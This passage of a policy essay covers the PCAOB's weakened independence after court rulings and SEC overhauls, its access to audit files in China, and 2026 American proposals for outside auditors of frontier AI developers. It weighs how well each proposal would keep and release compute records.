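The PCAOB inspected Beckstead and Watts, a small accounting firm in Nevada, criticised it in a published report and opened a formal investigation. The firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, a non-profit group it belonged to, sued to have the board declared unconstitutional.

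They argued mainly that the President had too little control over the board. The SEC could remove a member only after holding a hearing and finding that the member had wilfully broken the law, wilfully abused the job's powers, or failed without reasonable excuse to enforce the rules. Both sides in the case accepted that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or wrongdoing. So a President who thought a board member was doing a bad job could not dismiss that member, or dismiss the commissioners for refusing to do so.

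In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that these two layers of protection against removal together violated the Constitution. The Court struck out the limits on removing board members and kept the rest of the Act. It also rejected the argument that the SEC had no right to appoint the members. The PCAOB kept all its powers, but the SEC can now dismiss board members without giving a reason.

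The government argued that the SEC did not need to dismiss members at will because it already had broad power over the board's work. The majority thought changing the board's budget or powers was too crude a way to supervise one official, since the SEC might have to "destroy the Board in order to fix it". Since 2025 the SEC has used its control of the budget and its power over appointments to change the board's direction.

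In June 2026 the Supreme Court went further, ruling six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President needs no cause to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection against dismissal.

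The ruling did not deal with the SEC, but the President can probably dismiss its commissioners at will too, because the SEC, like the FTC, writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. That would end the one layer of protection that the 2010 ruling left above the PCAOB. The Court did not say whether a President can directly dismiss officials whom an agency's leaders appointed, as the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, but a President who controls the SEC would rarely need to dismiss them directly.

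### Three new boards in nine years

Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC in President Trump's first term, used expired terms to install five new PCAOB members in 2017. In 2021 Gary Gensler, President Biden's SEC chair, fired the board's chair, William Duhnke, and told the remaining members they could reapply for their seats. Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair in 2025, began a third overhaul that summer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* (2025).

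The PCAOB's policies changed with its members. Under Duhnke, inspectors reported fewer violations, penalties fell and the board abolished its two advisory groups. Under his successor, Erica Williams, the board updated a record seven standards in three years, imposed larger penalties and reported more violations. The accounting analyst Jack Ciesielski asked how the PCAOB could build institutional memory "if you have amnesia every four years".

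Deficiency rates rose up to 2023 and fell afterwards, and some of both changes may also reflect what each board wanted from its inspectors.

#### Abolition fails and the chair leaves

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC. Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, had recommended abolishing it, as George Kramer noted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The Senate removed the clause after its parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules for budget bills, which can pass with a simple majority, while an ordinary bill in practice needs 60 of the 100 senators. The PCAOB therefore survived because of a procedural rule, without winning a vote on whether it should exist.

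On 15 July 2025 Atkins announced that he had accepted Williams's "offer to resign". *SEC Chief Atkins Ousts Williams as PCAOB Chair Amid Regulatory Shift* (Ho, 2025) cites a source who said he had asked her to go, and Williams later said the same. She left a week after the announcement, and George Botic, another board member, became acting chair.

The SEC appointed four new members in January 2026 and kept Botic for continuity. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY partner who spent about four decades at large audit firms. The other three came from the White House budget office, the federal regulator of credit unions and the staff of a departing board member. Atkins said they would take the PCAOB "back to basics" (Soyoung Ho, 2026, *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board 'Back to Basics'*).

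The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets an accountant chair the PCAOB only after at least five years out of practice. The chair can still be someone who spent their whole career before then at a firm the PCAOB inspects.

### A smaller budget and lower pay

The SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362 million for 2026, 9.4% less than the year before. It also cut the total fee on public companies and brokers by 18.4%, to $306 million, the chair's pay by 52%, and the other board members' pay by 42%, CFO Dive (2026) reported. The board had proposed a 20% pay cut the previous October, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026).

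The PCAOB's budget had grown by about 40% in the four years before the cut, so even after the cut it was roughly a quarter higher than at the start of that period, ignoring inflation.

The cut in pay may matter more. Congress set up the PCAOB as a private corporation partly so that it could pay well above government rates and recruit from the private sector. In 2010 the chair earned $673,000. A lower salary could deter a younger expert who would have to give up a career at an audit firm. It matters least to a retired partner with a good pension.

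### Rules that the board loosened

One of Williams's main projects was QC 1000, a standard for audit firms' internal quality controls. It would have required any firm that audited more than 100 public companies to have someone from outside review the firm's main judgements about whether those controls worked. Andersen had no such reviewer when its senior partners approved Waste Management's accounts.

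The SEC approved the quality control standard in September 2024, but the PCAOB postponed it in August 2025. Reuters had reported that Atkins pushed for a delay after hearing from audit firms (Lynn, *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard*, 2026). In June 2026 the new board proposed to drop the outside reviewer, and it adopted the change on 9 September. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit firms, had supported the change. The rest of the standard is due to take effect on 15 December 2026, as are the amendments if the SEC approves them (Deloitte, *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard*, 2026).

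Some of the changes are easy to defend, such as removing the original standard's requirement that registered firms design a full system of controls even if they did no relevant audits. The outside reviewer is a greater loss, because this person would have seen problems inside the largest firms between inspections.

In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. Investors can still formally reach the board through its Investor Advisory Group, for which it was seeking new members that autumn. But the group's members are outside advisers, who have less day-to-day contact with the PCAOB's staff than a permanent office would.

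### Fewer disciplinary cases

The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) adds that the board had completed most of the year's cases before Williams left.

One large case can distort a year's total penalties, so the fall in penalties is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks. In 2024, KPMG's Dutch firm alone paid $25 million over cheating on training exams. The PCAOB then published no new disciplinary orders between 13 January and 21 July 2026, according to Soyoung Ho (2026), in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January with Hong Kong audit firm sanctions*. That gap is harder to explain without leniency. A new board needs time to review cases, but the PCAOB had kept one experienced member and had many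 investigators who already knew the cases.

Before the July order, King & Spalding's *The SEC's New SOX Group* reported that the PCAOB's enforcement staff had also shrunk, and predicted that a new SEC group would take over a substantial part of the PCAOB's cases. In August the SEC announced its own unit for accounting and auditing misconduct.

In November 2026 the PCAOB divided its remaining enforcement staff into five units. One investigates audits with signs of fraud, and three cover the largest firms, smaller American firms and foreign firms. The fifth, a "superintelligence unit", will assess the risks of using superintelligence in audits and support its appropriate use (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*). The PCAOB will work closely with the SEC's unit. Specialists may produce better cases, but it is unclear from the new structure whether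 the PCAOB will bring more.

### The argument that the board had gone too far

Christina Ho, a certified public accountant who sat on the board from 2021 until the overhaul, thinks the board needed restraint. Writing for the Cato Institute, she pointed out that its 2025 budget was larger than that of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates the much broader derivatives market. She also complained that inspectors fault auditors for missing paperwork even when the auditors reached the right conclusion about a company's accounts.

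The direct cost to companies is modest. If the roughly 8,400 companies that Ho counts paid the whole 2026 fee, the average would be about $36,000, and small companies would pay far less. Ho has a stronger case on indirect costs. Audit firms must rewrite their methods and retrain thousands of people for each new standard, and she says the PCAOB did not adequately measure the cost.

Ho also calculated that about 27% of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor faults, such as forms filed a few days late. These orders accounted for 6% of penalties. Late filing is probably quick to prove, so these cases may have taken much less than 27% of the investigators' time. Still, punishing such minor faults publicly made the PCAOB look petty and gave its opponents an easy example.

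She also cites a decline in restatements during a decade when inspectors reported more deficiencies. She takes this to mean that inspectors were measuring paperwork instead of audit quality. It could also mean that fear of inspection made auditors more careful, or that companies left more of their errors uncorrected.

Ho would prefer Congress to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC within three years and fund it through annual appropriations. If Congress refuses, she wants the SEC to take over enforcement and the PCAOB to inspect fewer individual audits at firms with good quality controls. She also wants to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, which one person now holds. Only the chair can call a board meeting. Ho complained about this arrangement after serving under Williams, but it also helps any SEC chair who wants to change the PCAOB quickly, because replacing one person changes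 both its agenda and its management.

### The argument that the board is now too weak

Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting and writes a newsletter about it, told CFO Dive that the smaller budget would limit enforcement most. She expected the PCAOB to continue in name while doing less to regulate the firms.

Kramer also suspects that findings may have been removed from the 2025 inspection reports. Firms have 30 days to dispute a draft report with the board. After the board approves the final version, they have up to 30 more days to ask the SEC to review it. While the SEC considers a request, the PCAOB normally publishes a version without the disputed findings. No such versions appeared in 2026, so Kramer thinks the board is more likely than the SEC to have removed any findings.

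Kramer is also concerned about links to EY, whose deficiency rate fell furthest. Logothetis and his chief of staff used to work there, as did the SEC's chief accountant. Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of any decision about EY's report, and is surprised that neither regulator had said that they did. He has no evidence that any of them intervened. On 22 October, six weeks after his article, the PCAOB published a staff update on the 2025 inspections, according to its *All Academics Updates* (2026). This partly answers his complaint that the PCAOB had said nothing about the improvement, but the draft findings remain secret.

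The evidence of political control is much stronger than the evidence that audit firms have influenced inspections. SEC chairs of both parties have openly replaced the board, and its policies have changed each time. The two kinds of influence can overlap, though. If Reuters was right about QC 1000, the audit firms could get the standard delayed by persuading the SEC chair instead of the PCAOB.

Ho thinks the PCAOB, which has the power to tax and punish companies, answers to too few elected people, while the critics think it can be strict with large firms only if politicians cannot easily punish it for doing so. Allison Henry, of the Pennsylvania Institute of Certified Public Accountants, shares some of both concerns. In Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (2026), she asks for fewer cases over technical errors and for protection from political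 swings, which make it hard for firms to plan.

### Access to audit files in China

The PCAOB had the most difficulty getting access in China, where authorities kept its inspectors from examining audit firms for more than a decade. Chinese law barred the firms from handing over, without government permission, papers that the government considered sensitive, and staff who disobeyed could go to prison. A Chinese auditor with an American-listed client therefore could not comply with both countries' rules.

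The PCAOB could have revoked the registration of firms that refused, but this would have punished them for obeying their own government and left many listed companies without an acceptable auditor. Congress found a better threat in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which worked in three steps:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting or investigating audit firms completely.
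2. If so, the SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms.
3. If a company is on the SEC's list for three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its shares in the United States. Congress later shortened this to two years.

The law affected more than 200 Chinese companies, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025). The threat would be lifted only if the PCAOB could see the papers for all the companies, not just those China chose.

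China began to give way in April 2022, when its securities regulator dropped a rule that Chinese agencies should carry out most on-site inspections, as IFLR's *PRIMER* explains. The two sides reached an agreement that August. The PCAOB then chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. Its staff saw complete working papers, kept the information they needed and interviewed the auditors directly, according to TMTPost. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they inspected.

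In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had complete access to the audit papers of Chinese firms and withdrew its earlier findings against China and Hong Kong. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* reported Williams as saying that only the threat of delisting had made this possible. The timing supports her, since China had refused access for years and changed its position as the deadline approached. A larger round of inspections followed in 2023, covering the Chinese firms of PwC, EY and Deloitte, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

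Doubts returned in February 2026, when Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether inspectors really had "robust access", amid suspicions that China was exploiting the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit deal*). Atkins did not describe a particular breach. Logothetis visited Hong Kong and mainland China that October, and by 10 November the PCAOB had announced no finding that access had ended.

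Access has led to at least some discipline. In July 2026, the PCAOB revoked the registration of Zhen Hui, a small Hong Kong firm, and fined the firm and its managing partner $60,000. The firm had issued six audit reports without the independent review the PCAOB requires. In three audits, it checked sales against the client's own invoices without finding out whether the client had done the work or received the money.

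The first step of the delisting law still depends on the PCAOB's judgement. A finding against China could eventually remove hundreds of companies from American markets, perhaps in the middle of trade talks, and the SEC can dismiss the board members who have to decide whether to make one. A government might want them to ignore real obstruction, or to announce a breach on weak evidence to gain an advantage in the talks.

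A similar threat for compute records could make exports of advanced chips depend on access to data centres' records. It would be weaker in one respect, because a data centre can go on using the chips it already has, while a company loses the benefit of its American listing as soon as trading stops.

### Which protections lasted

The PCAOB was hard to abolish because doing so takes an act of Congress. Its funding formula also lasted, but the formula only divides up a total that the SEC approves, so Atkins could shrink the PCAOB without asking Congress.

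The PCAOB met its duty to publish inspection reports fairly well. It published the reports on the largest firms in August 2026 instead of March, and they were detailed enough for an outsider to notice something odd. A compute law could also require the regulator to publish how many draft findings it dropped and at which stage.

Decisions that the board could make alone were the easiest to reverse. Members appointed by one SEC chair could postpone a standard, close an office or bring fewer cases without a vote in Congress. A compute law could give its regulator less discretion by setting a minimum number of inspections, or a deadline for acting on each unexplained gap in a developer's records.

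After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect such a regulator's leaders from dismissal if they exercise executive power. The Congressional Research Service suggests setting rules for how an agency makes decisions instead, such as requiring more than a bare majority of its members to agree. A law could require four of five members to approve the withdrawal of an inspection finding. That would add little protection at the PCAOB, where one SEC chair can appoint nearly the whole board. It would work better if the law also reserved seats for people the other party had chosen, though a President who could dismiss those members might leave their seats empty.

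## Audit rules and outside checks for AI developers in 2026

In 2026 American legislators began to copy parts of company auditing into AI law. Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, California set up a register of AI auditors, and members of Congress introduced a bill with two kinds of outside examiner. These measures borrow less from the rules Congress passed in 2002 to keep auditors independent of their clients. They also contain little about compute, although a compute threshold determines which developers the Illinois law and the federal bill cover.

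### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Its audit rule applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect in January 2027, starting with disclosure to the state and duties towards whistleblowers, and the audits start in January 2028.

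Each developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks, protecting unreleased weights from theft and handling incidents. Every year it must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its own plan. The auditor describes any material departures, assesses the developer's internal controls and signs the report. The report must also list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that compares California's plans with the Illinois bill.

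The developer picks the auditor, as in the client-pays model. The law firm Cooley reports that auditors need suitable expertise, must be free of the conflicts of interest that the Act specifies, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The last requirement is hard to apply because AI safety has no settled auditing standards. For company auditors, the PCAOB writes the standards and inspects the work. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency enforce the Act, and that private citizens cannot sue. Neither office specialises in supervising auditors.

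The Act makes more of the auditor's findings public than company auditing does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and give the report to both state offices. The developer must also keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026).

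OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill. Much of it would add little burden for them, since California and New York already require large developers to publish similar frameworks, but the audit requirement is new.

### The two examiners in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal bill on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

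The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as Illinois and then sorts developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance auditor, plus a licensed IVO |

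An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private assessor with a government licence, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue.

#### The compliance auditor

The compliance auditor does much the same job as the Illinois auditor, comparing a developer's conduct with its published framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. American auditors already worked under similar rules when Andersen audited Enron. Such rules don't address the fear of losing a client, which pressured Andersen's Houston partners.

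The auditor has a right to see all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. But the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of material. These limits are sensible when the material could include a model's weights, but they may leave the auditor without a file of its own. If the government later doubted the audit, it would have to ask the developer for the evidence, and the audit rules require the developer to keep only the report and any passages the developer redacted. An accounting firm, by contrast, must keep its working papers for seven years.

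An examiner on these terms could check compute records but could not be their custodian, because it might have nothing to keep or release.

The bill is also unclear about whether the government would see unredacted audit reports. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit report on request. Another requires a developer that redacts a published report to send the Under Secretary the full version. Congress would need to settle which clause applies to audits.

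#### The licensed verifier

The IVO has a broader job. It assesses whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, and not just whether the developer follows its own plan. Its work covers models that the developer uses only internally, and follows a fixed timetable:

1. At least once every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any problems.
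3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An IVO that revises an earlier finding must report the change within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model.

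Under these rules, Andersen could not have dealt with Waste Management's errors through a private list of promises. The rules are also stronger than Section 10A, which gives a company several chances to act before its auditor has to report to the SEC. An IVO's findings reach the government even if the developer fixes every problem right away.

The record-keeping rules are better too. The developer and the IVO must each keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years, and show them to the Under Secretary or the attorney general on request. If one shredded its copy, the other would still have one. The developer may impose security rules on the IVO, but these must be narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe in its report any limits on what it could see.

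The penalties fit these duties poorly. A developer that denies an IVO access faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, so by the eighth day it could owe more than Andersen paid over Waste Management. For a developer that barely counts as very large, a year of such fines would come to about a fifth of its average annual revenue. But the clause that sets the fines doesn't cover the duty to keep records. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, but an order would be of little use once the files were gone. General criminal law on destroying evidence would still apply to anyone who meant to obstruct the government.

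An IVO faces no fine for breaking the rules, and its main risk is losing its licence. Nobody could sue it over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from its wilful misconduct. The victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

Few firms would probably take the work without some protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity also removes much of what keeps an auditor honest in DeAngelo's theory. The bill restores part of it by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. An IVO therefore has a strong reason to put its doubts in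 the official report, whereas Andersen's staff mostly kept theirs in memos and emails.

The immunity covers only losses from catastrophes. If a developer's secrets leaked from an IVO's files, the developer could probably still sue.

#### Payment, rotation and consulting

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on who pays an IVO, how many years it may serve the same developer or what else it may sell. The developer must "retain" an IVO, which suggests that the developer would choose and pay it. Congress limited consulting by company auditors and required them to rotate partners, but this bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write them.

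Those rules must cover an IVO's sources of funding, and an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry. A strict reading of these requirements could exclude a Big Four firm that audits a developer's accounts or advises companies on AI, while a loose one might require little more than disclosure. The commerce secretary appoints the Under Secretary, so a new administration could change the rules about as easily as the PCAOB's new board loosened its standard on quality control.

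The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, and the bill does not require the same IVO to carry it out. This comes closer than any other American proposal to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The extra assessments would be much less useful if the government licensed only two or three IVOs, since each would know that the others might soon be checking its work. The GAO would have to report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence.

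#### Prospects in Congress

In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the start of November.

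A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, convenes on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act at once, the first IVO report could be more than two years away. The Under Secretary would have six months to write the licensing rules, developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO, and the IVO would have six months to report. Assessing the first applicants would take more time.

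The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. If it passed as written, it would probably override the Illinois audit requirement.

Anthropic circulated a rival draft in October. It would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to assess the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, Commerce would have to ask a court to block a dangerous model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary issue the order. Safety campaigners called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the risk thresholds and change the wording on state laws.

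### California's register of auditors

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two linked bills on AI auditors. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors, and SB 813 covers their standards and the certification of the best qualified as IVOs (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither bill requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an auditor. An earlier version of the state's 2025 law on those models included an annual audit requirement, but legislators removed it. Newsom also signed a separate bill requiring outside child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

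California's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations had objected to AB 1405, arguing in a letter that the California Assembly committee quotes that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. They wanted auditors to have certified credentials, a duty to protect trade secrets and legal consequences for misconduct. Their description of the profession is fair, although companies that dislike audits have an obvious reason to find fault with auditors. Illinois has set itself a 2028 deadline to find auditors who can follow standards that hardly exist yet. California is trying to write the standards before it looks for auditors.

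Under SB 813, ordinary auditors would check whether an AI system meets the minimum requirements of state law, and IVOs would judge whether it goes well beyond them. The state could suspend auditors for conflicts of interest, poor documentation or false statements in their reports. As the bill stood in July, a new commission would write the standards, unless a planned commission on online safety took over the work. Two of the new commission's seats would go to businesses that develop or use AI, and another to a licensed accountant with experience checking AI systems.

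The Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred practicing accountants from serving on the PCAOB, whereas California's plan would let AI companies help write the standards for their own auditors. The companies would hold only a minority of the seats, and the standards are voluntary for now, but later laws could make them compulsory.

### Which rules produce compute records

| Rule | What it reveals about compute | Who receives it |
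|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | No set figure; the auditor may see some records | The auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | No set figure; the developer may forbid copying | The auditor, perhaps only on the developer's premises |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (proposed) | No set figure, though regulations could add one | The IVO and the Commerce Department |
| California's auditor laws | Depends on the standards | Not yet clear |
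| EU AI Act | Training compute and training time | The European Commission |
| US export licensing | Foreign buyers and the number of chips approved | The Commerce Department |

Under the American audit laws, a developer has to hire an auditor only if it has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and it calculates that total itself. A newcomer that understated its utilisation to stay below the threshold would have no auditor to question the figure. This matters less for the largest developers, which already have models above the threshold, but even their auditors would have no specific duty to look for other models the developer had left out.

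The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee, but the registration form covers names, offices, owners and contacts, not chips, data centres or training runs. The Under Secretary could fill this gap without a new law, because the bill allows regulations to add further material to IVO reports. If regulations required an IVO to reconcile a developer's chips with its declared training runs every six months, the IVO would be doing most of a custodian's work.

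The European Union already collects some of this information. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the compute used and the training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers send these figures directly to the regulator rather than through an accounting firm or other custodian. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they could see some of the records, but only for that evaluation.

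The US government no longer requires comparable reports, but it holds detailed records on chips sold abroad because exporters need licences to send advanced chips to China. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published some of these records. They showed that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

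These licences have large gaps as compute records. None of the approved chips had been shipped by that date, so adding up the licences would have counted 880,000 chips that were not in China. The licences also don't cover chips that stay in the United States, and they can't show where a chip goes after its first sale. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

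How these records became public also matters for a custodian. The FRONTIER Act would exempt IVO reports from freedom-of-information requests, but such exemptions do not let an agency withhold documents from Congress. Developers would have to assume that a congressional committee could obtain anything a custodian sent to the Commerce Department, and that its chair might publish it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

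Some developers have agreed to outside checks before any law required them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access from inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the promise. Later that month, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included independent external auditors.

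METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) used internal company data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

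METR could therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion, which company auditors rarely do. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Anthropic's reason is serious, since a description of how AI speeds up research could be useful to every competitor, but a company would want to keep the same material from its rivals even if it had no concern about safety.

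The arrangement resembles what Anthropic asked legislators for in June. Its proposal, as the California Assembly committee describes it, would bar evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Evaluators would still be largely free to publish criticism, including of the company's redactions. Anthropic also suggested that governments pay evaluators or arrange a pooled fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. The pooled fund is close to what worked in Gujarat. The ban on keeping confidential details would prevent an evaluator from serving as a custodian, and a model's size is one of the figures a custodian would need to estimate training compute.

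An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have been in a stronger position than METR. Anthropic could still have redacted trade secrets from the public version of the report, but it would have had to describe and justify each redaction. The public would have seen no more of the evidence, but the Under Secretary would have received the full report directly and could have judged whether the redactions were reasonable.

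Anthropic also decided what the finding meant under its own safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Five days after METR published its assessment, the company declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. If a developer can decide when its own threshold applies, an outside measurement has no automatic consequence. A compute law could avoid this by stating in advance what happens when a custodian reports a total above the limit.

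### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who know which questions to ask and where the relevant records are. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

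The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, all three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something that company policy forbids. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened without seeing the investigation's findings and the messages. But other employees can become more careful about what they tell an evaluator without knowing who was right, and a developer could benefit from that caution even if it didn't intend to cause it.

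Existing law offers limited protection to employees who talk to outside evaluators. California's 2025 law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, but it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO access to a developer's personnel, but it has no clause against punishing them for what they disclose. A compute law could close this gap by making the custodian a lawful recipient of information about chips and training runs. It would also need to protect employees who volunteer information, because an examiner is unlikely to ask about a data centre it doesn't know exists.

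## Could accounting firms hold and release compute records?

The American audit laws and bills of 2026 create examiners for AI developers but don't assign anyone to keep compute records. Some researchers would give accounting firms a large role, others would leave the records with cloud companies or governments, and a few would have outsiders hold very little.

### Private auditors under a new overseer

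*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for private auditors. It proposes that outside organisations verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, using confidential material that includes how a developer allocates its compute. Auditors could include accounting firms, law firms, cybersecurity testing companies, specialist AI evaluators and government bodies. A large accounting firm could lead an audit and hire specialists for the technical parts, but would remain responsible for the whole audit. A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would write the standards, inspect the auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those that fell short.

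The plan grades audits by four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the plan recommends the second-lowest only for the most advanced developers. An auditor at the second-lowest level could reconcile a developer's chips with its declared training runs, but could not guarantee that the developer had no other chips.

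The weak point is that developers would pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may end up approving whatever the developers show them. They wanted progress towards another arrangement by the end of 2026, but did not recommend a specific one because there is little evidence on the alternatives. Illinois has since written the client-pays model into law.

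The overseer could also come under political pressure, as the PCAOB has. To guard against this, the plan would have several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single official could replace the whole board. Its funding would also come from several sources. Decisions would probably be slower, especially if the governments disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

### An auditor the developer does not choose

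In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying the auditor from a central fund. The paper is mostly about software that makes decisions about people, such as hiring tools, but the argument applies equally well to compute.

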